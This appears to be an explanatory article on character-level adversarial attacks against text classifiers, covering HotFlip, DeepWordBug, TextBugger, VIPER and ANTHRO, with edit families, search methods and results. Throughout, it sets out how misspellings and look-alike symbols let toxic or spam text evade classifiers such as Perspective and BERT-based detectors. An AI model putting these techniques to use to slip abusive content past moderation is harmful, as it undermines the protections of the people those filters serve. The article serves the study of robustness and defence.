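# Character-level adversarial text perturbations and the diversity of the examples they produce

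## Text classifiers, tokens and adversarial examples

A character-level adversarial perturbation changes a few letters or symbols in a text so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer, though people still read the text correctly. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples that each change one letter. Its classifier sorted news items into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. It labelled a sentence World, with 57% confidence, when the sentence described the South African township of Soweto marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism". Changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the label to Science/Technology, with 95% confidence. In another item, on British politics, changing "opposition" to "oBposition" switched the label from World, with 75% confidence, to Business, with 94%.

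Developers collect adversarial examples to test their models and to train more robust ones. A thousand examples may be of limited use if they all exploit the same weakness, so a collection's diversity matters as well as its size.

### How a classifier reads a misspelt word

A text classifier is a function that takes a string of characters and returns one score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is the model's answer. A final step usually rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which are the "confidences" in the Soweto example. They measure how far one label leads the others inside the model, and a confidence of 95% doesn't necessarily mean the model is right 95% of the time. An edit changes a correct answer if it makes any other label score higher than the correct one. Spam and abuse detectors often return a single score instead, and the operator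 decides how high it must be for a message to be flagged.

Before a classifier scores a text, a tokeniser splits the text into units, and the classifier looks up a list of numbers (an embedding) for each unit. The effect of a misspelling depends a good deal on this step.

A word-level model has a fixed dictionary and replaces every word outside it with one symbol, the unknown token, so "MooP", "moood" and "zebrq" all become the same input. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, built an attack called DeepWordBug that exploits this. They point out that 26 letters allow about 8 billion strings of seven letters, while a dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words, so a misspelling should rarely produce another word. This calculation slightly understates the chance of producing one, because strings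 one letter away from a real word are much more likely to be words than random strings are. For example, removing the first letter of "ships" gives "hips". Still, one wrong letter is usually enough to effectively remove a word from the input.

Most current language models use subword tokenisers, which learn a vocabulary of words and word pieces from a large body of text. Byte-pair encoding, the best-known method, starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. WordPiece also merges, but picks the merges that make the training text most probable. Unigram starts with a very large set of candidate pieces and discards the least useful. With all three methods, common words tend to get their own token, while rarer words are split into pieces even when spelt correctly. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the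 example of "Ostriches", which one tokeniser splits into "O", "str", "ich" and "es".

A typo also splits a familiar word into fragments. The model's training data contained "mood" many thousands of times as one token, but a misspelling of it becomes two or three tokens that rarely appeared in that order. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) show in *TokSuite* that, after a single spacing error in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (day count), the Llama 3.2 tokeniser produces "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", none of which corresponds to an original word. They also note that the effect depends on the tokeniser's training text. If that text contained "teh" often enough, "teh" may well have its own token, in which case it is not split. Many subword tokenisers also include the 256 possible byte values, so they can encode any symbol. Those without this fallback may still use an unknown token for an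 unfamiliar character.

Character-level and byte-level models don't rely on a word vocabulary, so a misspelling can't turn a known word into an unknown one. Their input for "mooP" differs from their input for "mood" in one unit out of four. (Bytes and characters coincide for plain English letters, but a Cyrillic "а" that looks just like the Latin one takes two bytes instead of one.) Misspellings can still fool such models. The classifier in the Soweto example read characters, and changing one letter was enough. Ebrahimi and colleagues' explanation is that a character-level network computes an embedding for any string, so a misspelt word gets its own position among the real words and can end up closer to the wrong ones. When they changed "talk" to "taln", the nearest words in their network were "tall", "tale", "tales" and "talent".

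In the best controlled comparison, reading text as bytes helped much more with some kinds of error than with others. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models of about a billion parameters each, varying the tokeniser but keeping the architecture, training data and starting values the same. They tested the models on easy questions in clean and altered form. On English spelling and grammar errors, the byte-level model lost 4% of its original accuracy, against an average of 11% for all 14. On English "noise", which includes typos, stray spaces and scanning errors, it lost 14%, hardly better than the average of 15%. These were the kinds of error that users make, and none had been selected to mislead a model.

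### What counts as an adversarial example

Write f(x) for the label that the model predicts for a text x, and h(x) for the label that a careful human reader would give. Suppose the model is right to begin with, so that f(x) = h(x). An altered text x′ is then an adversarial example for x, within a limit of k, if

- f(x′) ≠ f(x): the model's answer changes;
- d(x, x′) ≤ k: the distance between the two texts is at most k;
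- h(x′) = h(x): the human label stays the same.

The first two conditions are the formal definition in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which calls a model k-robust at x if no text within distance k changes its answer. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), states the third in words: the perturbation should not change the true label. Any wrong answer satisfies the definition, but a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer, which is harder.

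No program can verify the third condition, since it concerns what people would say. In practice, researchers keep k small, hope that small changes preserve meaning, and sometimes ask people. Ebrahimi and colleagues had crowd workers label 600 news items, half of them altered to fool the classifier. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones, a drop of less than two percentage points. But they disagreed with the official label on about one clean item in eight, so "the human label" is not always well defined in practice.

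Two texts can be a small distance apart and still differ in meaning. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with Perspective, a service from Google and its sister company Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity. Perspective gave 84% to a comment ending "you're an idiot", but only 20% when "idiot" was misspelt as "idiiot". The insult is intact, so the misspelt comment is an adversarial example. When "not" was added, so that the comment ended "you're not an idiot", the score was still 73%. This is the opposite error, because the edit reversed the meaning and the score should have changed accordingly. That edit added four characters (three letters and a space). Another edit in the paper, spacing out "Screw" as "S c r e w", also added four but kept the meaning, so the number of added characters does not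 show whether an edit preserves meaning.

Adversarial examples also differ from random noise because someone searched for them. Gao and colleagues measured the effect of this search. Their word-level classifier correctly labelled 90.5% of the items in AG's News, a standard collection of news stories. With a limit of 30 edits per item, misspelling randomly chosen words reduced accuracy to 89.3%, while misspelling the words that mattered most to the classifier reduced it to 24.8%.

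That gap needs some caution. The items average about 41 words, and each edit goes to a different word, so an attack that makes every edit it is allowed misspells roughly three words in four. It is surprising that random edits on this scale lower accuracy by only a point or so, and doubtful that a reader would call the result a small change. On a collection of emails, however, random misspellings alone lowered the same kind of classifier's accuracy from 96.4% to 67.8%. Random noise and attacks differ in degree, and the size of the difference depends on the task.

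### Edit distance

For images, d usually measures how much the pixel values have changed. Text has no such scale, since nothing lies halfway between the characters "d" and "P", so d is usually the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other.

A recursive rule computes the Levenshtein distance between two strings. If one string is empty, the distance is the length of the other. If both strings begin with the same character, the distance is the same as between the strings without their first characters. If the first characters differ, the distance is 1 plus the smallest of three values: the distance after dropping the first character of both strings (a substitution), of the first string only (a deletion), or of the second string only (an insertion).

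Abad Rocamora and colleagues give examples of edit distance. "Hello" is one edit away from "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo", and two from "Haloo", where "e" becomes "a" and the second "l" becomes "o". Swapping two different adjacent letters also takes two edits, as when "Team" becomes "Taem", though a typist would think of it as a single slip. Swapping the two "l"s of "Hello" takes none, because the string does not change. A limit of one edit therefore rules out every swap that changes the string, and results for attacks that swap letters are not directly comparable with results for attacks that substitute them unless the limit allows for this.

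The number of texts an attack can reach grows very fast with the number of edits. For a text of n characters and an alphabet of q symbols, at most (q + 1)(2n + 1) strings lie within distance 1. With 100 characters and an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, this bound is 5,628. Within distance 2, it is about 32 million. A computer can test a model on every single-character edit of a short text, but not on every combination of five edits, so attacks need a search method.

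### What the attacker knows, and how to count successes

In a white-box attack, such as HotFlip, the attacker has the model, including its parameters, and can calculate how changing each character would affect the scores. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the output. DeepWordBug and the attack on Perspective are black-box attacks that rely on the model returning a score. If the model returns only a label, the attacker learns much less from each attempt, because a nearly successful edit produces the same output as a useless one.

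Two measures are in common use. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example. Accuracy under attack is the share of all inputs that the model still labels correctly once the attacker has finished. If the attacker leaves alone the inputs that the model already gets wrong, the two are linked:

accuracy under attack = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

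The fall in accuracy from 90.5% to 24.8% on AG's News thus corresponds to a success rate of about 73%. Neither accuracy nor success rate means much without the edit distance. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested attacks on BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, with news items from the same collection. They report that their own attack, Charmer, succeeded on 98.51% of inputs with an average edit distance of 3.68, while DeepWordBug succeeded on 60.51% with an average of 11.75.

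### From spam filters to toxic comments

Spammers were evading text classifiers before deep learning. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spammers who padded their messages with innocent words and broke up suspicious ones with punctuation. Dalvi and colleagues modelled this as a game against a simple filter that adds up a weight for each feature of a message, such as a word, and compares the total with a threshold. The attacker knows every weight, incurs a penalty for each change, and looks for the changes that get the message through with the smallest total penalty. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought it unrealistic that a spammer would know the weights, so they let the attacker learn by sending test messages. For filters of this type that register only which words are present, and with all changes counted equally, they proved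 that a manageable number of tests is enough to find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

In February 2017, Hosseini and colleagues tested the old trick of inserting punctuation into words on Perspective, a neural network that scores toxicity. They edited nine sample phrases from Perspective's website by hand, trying variants until the score dropped. Changing "stupid" to "st.upid" cut one phrase's score from 86% to 2%. Nine phrases are too few to show how often such edits work, and the researchers also found Perspective fairly robust to random misspellings of toxic words. *All You Need is "Leet"* (Kahu and Ahuja, 2025) retested the altered phrases and found that Perspective gave them high toxicity scores.

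Jigsaw had meanwhile developed a byte-level model, partly because fixed vocabularies handle deliberate misspelling poorly. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) tested it on comments in which they had replaced up to half of the letters with readable stand-ins, such as "4" or "@" for "a". It outperformed the older system and two subword models at every level of replacement, but all of them did worse as more letters were replaced. Perspective API will close after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

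## The families of character edits

Different rules produce the dot in "st.upid", the extra letter in "idiiot" and the "4" that stands for "a" in Jigsaw's tests. Each rule defines a perturbation family, which determines the strings an attack can produce. Any search for the most damaging string is limited to that set.

### Edits to letters and spaces

Most attacks build on four operations: inserting a character, deleting one, substituting one for another, and swapping two neighbours. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) compares attacks by the operations they use. HotFlip inserts, deletes and substitutes characters, but doesn't swap them. DeepWordBug and *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) use all four operations.

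Other families restrict these operations or apply them several times. A keyboard typo, for example, is a substitution of a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. The table shows ten kinds of edit applied to the phrase "good film".

| Kind of edit | Result | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | good fillm | 1 |
| Deletion | good flm | 1 |
| Keyboard typo | good fikm | 1 |
| Swap of adjacent letters | good flim | 2 |
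| Added space | go od film | 1 |
| Joined words | goodfilm | 1 |
| Repeated letters | gooood film | 2 |
| Removed vowels | gd flm | 3 |
| Look-alike symbols | g00d fi1m | 3 |
| Sound-alike spelling | gud philm | 4 |

Edit distance is a poor guide to readability. Most people could read "gud philm" aloud and understand it as "good film", though it is four edits away. "Good firm" is only one edit away and means something else.

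Scrambling rearranges several letters at once. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017) distinguishes a single swap ("noise" to "nosie") from a scramble of the inner letters ("nisoe") and a scramble of the whole word ("iones"). The inner scramble follows the popular claim that people can read a jumbled word if its first and last letters stay in place. With those two letters fixed, an attacker has far more options in long words than in short ones. The inner letters of "noise" have five other arrangements, while those of "adversarial" have 90,719.

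Not all of those arrangements are easy to read. *From Hero to Zéroe* (Eger and Benz, 2020) catalogues ten attacks meant to leave human readers largely unaffected, and illustrates each on the sentence "Adversarial attacks are harmless." The inner scramble gives "Aadrreavsil aacttks are hmarsels", which takes some effort to read. Eger and Benz included the scramble of whole words only for completeness, since they did not expect people to cope well with it. The catalogue also contains truncation, which cuts off a word's last letter, and "intruders", which repeat one random symbol inside a word, as in "h}ar}m}less".

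Several of these edits imitate habits from text messages and social media. Khan, Ahmad and Sohn (2023), in *An Efficient Character-Level Adversarial Attack Inspired by Textual Variations*, tried to copy those habits more closely. Eger and Benz remove vowels to turn "adversarial attacks" into "dvrsrl ttcks", but Khan, Ahmad and Sohn keep the first letter of each word, which gives "advrsrl attcks". A gentler version drops only the unstressed vowels, so "consistently" becomes "cnsistntly".

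### Look-alike symbols

A look-alike edit replaces a character with one of similar shape. The simplest kind is "leetspeak", which uses digits and symbols from an ordinary keyboard, such as "3" for "e". Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character in the world's writing systems, contains far more look-alikes.

Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, built an attack called VIPER on this. For each character in a text, VIPER decides at random, with probability p, whether to replace it, and then picks one of up to 20 look-alikes. It needs no access to the model. Its effect on readers depends on how one defines "look-alike", and Eger and colleagues compared three definitions:

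- **By image.** They drew each character as a picture of 24 by 24 pixels and looked for the most similar pictures. This can turn a letter into a different letter, such as "h" into "b".
- **By name.** They used the official Unicode descriptions and chose characters described as the same letter in the same case. "À", for instance, is "Latin capital letter A with grave". Some of these matches look quite different: the Cyrillic "и" counts as a small "i" but resembles a mirrored "n".
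- **By hand.** They picked one accented version of each English letter, such as "ĉ" for "c".

On average, the first two definitions have only four or five of a character's 20 look-alikes in common. They also allow far more variety than the third. "Good film" has eight letters, so with one accented version of each, there are 2⁸ − 1 = 255 ways to alter it. With 20 alternatives for each letter, there are 21⁸ − 1, or about 38 billion.

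To test readability, Eger and colleagues asked six university employees and students to write down the original sentences. Even when p was 0.8, participants recovered at least 93% of the characters on average under all three definitions. Replacement by image was the hardest to undo, partly because it also altered numbers. With the hand-picked accents, participants got 75% of sentences exactly right, compared with 72.5% for unaltered sentences, but they copied a slightly larger share of characters wrongly. Eger and colleagues suggest this higher character error rate may be because more of the accented sentences happened to contain quotation marks, which people often copied wrongly.

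Language software did much worse. Three programs that label words by part of speech fell below 60% of their original accuracy when p was 0.4. The software did about as badly on the hand-picked accents as on replacement by name, although people found the accents much easier. How hard an edit is for people is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a model.

### Sound-alike spellings

An ideal sound-alike edit changes a word's spelling but not its pronunciation. Eger and Benz generate such spellings with two neural networks. The first translates a word's letters into phonemes, the units of sound, and the second translates the phonemes back into letters, often choosing different ones. Some results sounded quite different from the original word, so Eger and Benz added a step that compares the pronunciation of the original and the new spelling and discards poor matches. Even so, their example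 contains "Advorcariel" for "adversarial", which an English reader would probably pronounce with a hard "c".

Khan and colleagues use simpler rules. They replace parts of words with digits or letters that sound similar, as in "8mosphere" for "atmosphere". They also replace whole words with a code for their main consonant sounds, which turns "architect" into "ARKTKT", a form that few readers would probably recognise.

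Eger and Benz tested their catalogue on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that improved on BERT. Sound-alike spellings did the least damage. Even at the heaviest setting, RoBERTa lost at most 10 percentage points of its original score in any of three tasks. Look-alike symbols lowered its score by more than 40 points at the lightest setting in the task of judging how two sentences relate. Inserted symbols lowered its score by more than 80 points at the heaviest setting in labelling parts of speech.

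This ranking is rough because the same setting produces different numbers of edits in different families. Truncation removes one letter from each selected word, while insertion adds more symbols to longer words. A family may look more damaging just because it changes more of the text.

### Spellings collected from people

The rules so far are researchers' guesses about how people misspell, but one can also collect real misspellings. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) describes collecting this natural noise from small corrections in Wikipedia's edit histories and from hand-corrected essays. However, only 20–50% of the words in its test texts, depending on the language, had a recorded misspelling.

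These sources contain mainly accidental misspellings. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) also sought spellings that people choose on purpose. Their system, ANTHRO, extracted more than 600,000 human-written spellings from more than 18 million texts in nine collections. They favoured collections with hate speech, personal attacks and sensitive search queries, since people who write such things often disguise their words.

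The main difficulty is to work out that "dirrrty" stands for "dirty". ANTHRO assumes that a respelling sounds like the original and differs from it by only a few letters. To compare sounds, it adapts Soundex, an old method for indexing surnames. Soundex keeps a name's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. Le and colleagues made two changes:

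- Their version treats a symbol such as "0" or "@" as the letter it resembles.
- It can keep the first k + 1 characters instead of only the first, because the original method gives the same code to many words that sound different.

ANTHRO groups the words in its collection by code. With k = 1, "democrats" and "demokRATs" share the code DE5263, and "dirty" and "dirrrty" share DI630. To find respellings of a word, ANTHRO takes the words with the same code and keeps those within d edits of it. "DemokRATs" is one edit from "democrats" if one ignores capitals, and "dirrrty" is two edits from "dirty". A higher k and a lower d yield fewer but more reliable matches. Le and colleagues set both to 1 in their experiments. The attack then replaces words in a text with these respellings, starting with the words that most influence the classifier.

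They first checked how many of each attack's spellings people actually use. They had each attack generate every spelling it could for more than 3,000 offensive words, then searched for those spellings in 34 million online news comments. They found 55.7% of ANTHRO's spellings, 7.1% of TextBugger's, and less than 0.3% of VIPER's and DeepWordBug's. The test favored ANTHRO, because all its spellings come from human writing, much of it also online news comments. The gap between ANTHRO and TextBugger is also smaller in absolute terms. About 16,000 of ANTHRO's spellings appeared, compared with about 11,000 of TextBugger's, which had generated five times as many in total.

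Le and colleagues attacked BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that detect toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying, aiming to make abusive texts pass as harmless. ANTHRO succeeded on 71–82% of texts against BERT and 78–93% against RoBERTa, depending on the task. TextBugger did better than ANTHRO against BERT but worse against RoBERTa. One reason is that this version of BERT ignores capitals, so changing "democrats" to "democRATs" has no effect on it.

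They repeated the test after removing accents from the texts, converting look-alike symbols to ordinary letters and running a spelling corrector. ANTHRO still succeeded on 73.7% of texts on average, and TextBugger on 66.3%. VIPER had succeeded almost every time against RoBERTa, but its success rate fell below 20%. The paper's headline success rates of about 83% and 91% are for a combined attack, which can choose between ANTHRO's and TextBugger's spellings for each word.

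Combining families of edits can make an attack more effective. Le and colleagues trained a classifier that reads only the sound codes of words. ANTHRO alone succeeded against it on at most 15% of texts. ANTHRO combined with TextBugger succeeded on 86% of toxic comments and 92% of cyberbullying texts, because TextBugger's edits often change how a word sounds.

Perspective, the toxicity detection service, was also vulnerable in 2022. When Le and colleagues randomly replaced half of the words in 200 toxic comments with human-written spellings, its precision fell from 0.95 to 0.82. The combined attack reduced precision to 0.12.

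In the final test, people saw an original text with ANTHRO's version and TextBugger's version, and chose which one kept the meaning better and which one a human was more likely to have written. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ANTHRO scored 0.82 for meaning among crowd workers and 0.75 among professional annotators. For resemblance to human writing, it scored about 0.7 in both groups. These preferences are clear, but each comparison rests on only about 50 data points. Some participants said they relied on what they had seen on Reddit or YouTube, so they thought "ign0rant" looked human but "ignorajt" did not.

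### Constraints, and how much they exclude

Most attacks limit their edits to keep the text readable. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) sets typical limits. An attacker may change only the inner letters of a word, and may not edit words of fewer than four letters or stop words (very common words such as "the" and "with"). Li and colleagues swap letters only in words of more than four letters, and add spaces only to words of fewer than six letters, since a longer word might split into two real words. Ebrahimi and colleagues require that the new string not be in the vocabulary.

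"Good film" is short enough to count what such rules exclude. It has nine characters, including the space, and with 26 letters and the space there are 27 possible symbols. One edit can produce:

- 8 different strings by deletion, since removing either "o" gives the same result;
- 9 × 26 = 234 by substitution;
- 10 × 27 − 9 = 261 by insertion. There are ten places to insert a symbol, but adding a copy of a character just before it or just after it gives the same string, which removes nine duplicates.

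That makes 503 strings at edit distance 1. If the first and last letters of each word must stay in place and the attacker may not add or remove spaces, 255 remain. Forbidding dictionary words removes only a few more, including "god film", "gold film" and "good firm".

There are far fewer possible swaps, even before any constraints apply. "Good film" has eight pairs of neighbouring characters, and swapping the two "o"s changes nothing, so seven swaps remain. If the first and last letters of each word are fixed, only "good flim" is left. Pruthi and colleagues' rules permit this swap because "film" has four letters, but Li and colleagues require more than four, which leaves the phrase with no permitted swaps. A small difference in a constraint can therefore rule out every swap for short words.

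For longer texts and more edits, exact counting becomes difficult, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues give bounds. A text of n characters has n + 1 gaps, counting those at the two ends, which makes 2n + 1 slots in total. Each edit puts one of q symbols, or nothing, into one slot. A symbol in a gap is an insertion, and nothing in place of a character is a deletion. Hence the limit of (q + 1)(2n + 1) strings within one edit, mentioned earlier. With k edits, the text may grow along the way, and the number N of strings within distance k satisfies

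(q^(k+1) − 1) / (q − 1) ≤ N ≤ (q + 1)^k × (2(n + k) − 1)^k

The lower bound is the number of strings that can be made by adding up to k symbols at the end. For "good film", the upper bound with one edit is 532, close to the true number of 504 (the 503 strings and the original). The upper bound rises to about 346,000 with two edits and 267 million with three. The lower bounds for two and three edits are 757 and 20,440, so the true numbers could be well below the upper bounds. But both bounds grow exponentially with k.

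Constraints also affect how secure a model seems. In one test by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, an attack that obeyed all the usual constraints succeeded on 0.96% of inputs against a model with a defence designed for typos. Relaxing a single constraint raised the success rate to as much as 98.09%. They call such constraints unrealistic because real attackers can add or remove spaces freely.

The examples in a paper don't always follow its stated rules. Li and colleagues illustrate added spaces with "f oolish" and "awfull y", although both words have seven letters and their rule only allows splitting words of up to five. Eger and Benz say that vowel removal skips words of up to three letters, but their example shortens "are" to "r". Anyone reproducing an attack should therefore check the code as well as the description.

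### When an edited text keeps its label

When an edit produces a nonsense word, the reader usually has only one plausible guess at the original word. Edits that produce another real word are harder for the reader to correct, because the reader has no sign that anything is wrong.

Changing one letter turns "The film is not good" into "The film is now good", which flips the correct sentiment label from negative to positive. A classifier that changes its answer is therefore correct. Attacks usually edit only words of at least four letters, and ruling out edits like this one is a good reason for that minimum.

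Keeping the first and last letters unchanged gives less protection against turning one word into another. Deleting one inner letter turns "friend" into "fiend", and swapping two inner letters turns "united" into "untied". Both edits satisfy all of Pruthi and colleagues' constraints. They chose to test sentiment and paraphrase detection because, they argue, one or two character edits do not change the labels in these tasks. That is probably true of most edits, but changing "a loyal friend" to "a loyal fiend" makes the phrase less positive.

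A ban on edits that produce dictionary words would exclude all of these cases. It would also exclude some harmless edits, such as "a very god film" in a review, where a reader will assume that the writer meant "good". The rest of the sentence determines whether the label survives. One of TextBugger's edits in Le and colleagues' study shortened "garbage" to "garage". A reader can still guess the insult in "this product is garage", but nobody would suspect an edit in "he left it in the garage".

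Le and colleagues also list "gabrage", which swaps the "r" and "b" in "garbage", as an edit that may distort the word's meaning. This example seems less convincing because "gabrage" is not a word, and most readers would probably recognize "garbage" even if they noticed the mistake.

Even respellings written by people can change a word's meaning. In *CRYPTEXT*, Le, Yiran and colleagues (2023) describe a larger successor to ANTHRO, with over two million words and respellings in more than 400,000 sound groups. They note that people write "democRATs" or "repubLIEcans" to add an opinion. When they searched Twitter for "democrats", 67% of the posts they found were negative, compared with 87% when the search also included respellings of the word. A topic classifier can treat "democRATs" as a harmless variant, but the respelling adds information about sentiment, so a sentiment classifier that changes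 its answer may well be correct.

The same edit can thus produce an adversarial example for one task and a legitimately different text for another.

### Readable and unnoticed

An adversarial change to an image can be too small to see. Pruthi and colleagues say that changes to text are all perceptible, which makes it less clear what should count as an adversarial example. One exception is replacing a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic "а", which looks identical in many fonts. For most edits, though, it is one question whether people notice the change and another whether they can still read the text.

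In the HotFlip study, Ebrahimi and colleagues found that crowd workers identified the topics of altered news items almost as accurately as those of clean ones, which shows that the edits rarely changed the label. The result doesn't show that people could read each edited word, as VIPER's participants had to, because the workers could often identify the topic from other words in the item.

Li and colleagues had 297 crowd workers judge 500 original and 500 altered texts, labeling film reviews as positive or negative and Wikipedia comments as toxic or not. The workers correctly labeled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. Almost all of the errors in both groups came from a few inherently ambiguous texts.

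The workers also marked anything that looked suspicious or wrong. They found 30.1% of TextBugger's edits and 38.0% of the mistakes already in the texts, so the edits were, if anything, less conspicuous than ordinary errors. Added spaces were the easiest to spot, followed by substituted characters. They noticed "0" in place of "o" but seldom noticed "1" in place of "l".

These figures somewhat understate how noticeable character edits are. TextBugger can also replace a word with a similar word, and people found those replacements the hardest to spot. Without them, the share of edits that people noticed would be higher than 30.1%. The setting also matters, because about a third of all the errors in the sample were there before the attack, and a misspelling stands out less in an online comment than in an edited news article.

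A spammer may only need edits that the recipient can read. An attacker who must also get past a human moderator needs edits that look innocent. Le and colleagues compare ANTHRO and TextBugger on a related property, whether an edit looks like something a person would write. "Mor0ns" is easy to notice and read, and it looks like a person wrote it because the spelling is familiar.

### Other scripts

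The same family of edits can have different effects even across languages that use the Latin alphabet. Adding an accent does little harm to an English word, but in German it can change the meaning, since "schon" means "already" and "schön" means "beautiful". ANTHRO's sound codes are designed for English, and Le and colleagues warn that they may not work for other languages.

In Chinese, several families disappear or change form. A Chinese character usually represents a whole syllable with its own meaning, so editing one character changes much more than editing one letter does in English. Many words have just two characters, so an edit that keeps the first and last fixed has nothing to change. There are no vowels to remove and normally no spaces between words. Most people type the pronunciation and then select a character from a list, so a typical typo is a wrong character with the right sound.

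Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *SemAttack*, adapted character edits to Chinese. For each character, they collected similar-looking characters from a list covering more than 9,000 common characters, and up to five characters with the same pronunciation. In one example, they replaced 什 with 甚, which sounds the same in the word for "what", in a headline about what can attract "our overseas students". This substitution, which people often make by accident, changed a classifier's label from education news to entertainment news.

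The restriction to similar characters is necessary partly because the alphabet is so large. The headline has 16 characters, including punctuation. With an alphabet of 9,000 characters, there are at most 9,001 × 33, or about 297,000, strings within one edit of it. The bound is 924 for an English text of the same length with an alphabet of 27 symbols.

With full access to the model, the attack succeeded on 96.6% of Chinese news items using only these typo-like substitutions, and on 42.4% of English restaurant and business reviews using only typos. But the attack changed 20.1% of the units in the Chinese texts and only 4.7% of those in the English ones, and the tasks also differed, so these rates don't show that Chinese models are twice as fragile.

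Wang and colleagues found that human accuracy on Chinese news was 94.0% for clean texts and 93.7% for altered ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems that character edits leave text readable, because the altered texts could also contain words replaced by near-synonyms, and participants chose between only two labels, the correct one and the attacker's target. A reader who could not make out an altered character might still have picked the right label from the rest of the headline.

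## How attacks choose which characters to change

An attack must choose where to make each edit and what to change there. The one-line review "a warm and funny film" has 21 characters. With an alphabet of 26 letters and the space, there are 21 × 26 = 546 ways to substitute one character, and at most 28 × 43 = 1,204 strings lie within one edit. An attacker could try all of these, but not every combination of several edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that finding the best attack is NP-hard even for convex classifiers, which are mathematically simple, so no known method is always both exact and fast.

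Attacks therefore estimate which edits are promising and test only those. HotFlip, DeepWordBug, TextBugger and Charmer do this in different ways, and the review makes them easy to compare. Suppose that a classifier labels it positive with 95% confidence. (All confidences for this review are hypothetical.)

### HotFlip: estimates from the gradient

HotFlip is a white-box attack on models that read characters. It changes characters to increase the model's loss J, which for a classifier is usually −log p, where p is the model's confidence in the correct label. The loss rises as confidence falls. At 95% confidence, it is 0.05. With only two labels, the model's answer changes when p drops below 50% and the loss passes 0.69.

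The model receives each character as a "one-hot" vector, a list with one entry for every symbol in the alphabet. The entry for the character that is present equals 1 and all others equal 0. Replacing character a with character b therefore subtracts 1 from the entry for a and adds 1 to the entry for b. The gradient contains the derivative of the loss with respect to every entry, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that entry changes. To a first approximation, then,

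J(x′) − J(x) ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

where both derivatives belong to the position of the edit. Suppose that, at the third letter of "funny", the derivative is 0.7 for "m" and −0.2 for "n". The estimated increase from writing "fumny" is 0.7 − (−0.2) = 0.9. That would raise the loss from 0.05 to 0.95 and lower the confidence to about 39%, enough to change the answer.

HotFlip is fast because one forward pass through the network, which computes the answer, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient, give all 21 × 27 = 567 derivatives. It can then estimate the effect of all 546 substitutions by subtraction, whereas testing them would take 546 forward passes. But the formula treats the loss as a straight line. A substitution changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, and a neural network's loss can curve a lot over that distance, so the edit with the best estimate is not always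 the one that increases the loss most.

Insertions and deletions need one more step, because they shift the rest of the word. The model stores each word in a fixed number of places and fills the unused ones with padding:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | f | u | n | n | y | padding |
| "x" inserted | f | u | x | n | n | y |
| "u" deleted | f | n | n | y | padding | padding |

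Inserting "x" changes places 3, 5 and 6. HotFlip treats this as three substitutions ("n" to "x", "y" to "n" and padding to "y") and adds up their estimates. Deleting "u" also changes three places. An edit near the start of a long word can change many more, so its total would be hard to compare with the estimate for a single substitution. HotFlip therefore divides each total by √(2N), where N is the number of substitutions. This is the length of the vector that represents the edit, since each substitution contributes one −1 and one +1. HotFlip divides the estimate for inserting "x" by √6 and the estimate for a single substitution by √2.

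One edit is often not enough, so HotFlip uses beam search to find several that work well together. At each of r steps, it extends every altered text it has kept by one edit, then keeps the b most promising results. It scores a sequence of edits by adding up their estimated effects, recomputing the gradient on the current text before each edit.

Each step takes at most b forward and b backward passes, so the total number of passes grows in proportion to b × r, written O(br). Querying the model about every possible substitution would take O(brL|V|) queries, where L is the length of the text and |V| is the size of the alphabet. For the review, with b = 10 and r = 2, br is 20 and brL|V| is 11,340.

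Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a tenth of the AG's News test set, using a beam of 10 and changing at most 10% of the characters. They varied how confident the model had to be in its wrong answer for the attack to count as a success. Even when they required 90% confidence, beam search succeeded on more than 90% of the items. When they required 50%, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. Greedy search, which keeps only the best text at each step, was less effective, especially at high confidence. With no confidence requirement and only substitutions, HotFlip succeeded on 98.16% of the full test set.

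HotFlip did far better than a black-box attacker that made random character changes. This is a weak baseline, though, because a black-box attacker can also work out which parts of the text matter.

HotFlip's larger limitation is that it needs a derivative for each character. In a subword model, changing one letter may replace one token with three, and no entry in the model's input corresponds to that change.

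### DeepWordBug: ranking the words

DeepWordBug needs only the model's scores. It first ranks the words by importance and then misspells the most important ones. Gao and colleagues tried four ways to rank them. Write F for the model's confidence in its original label. The scores for the word in position i are:

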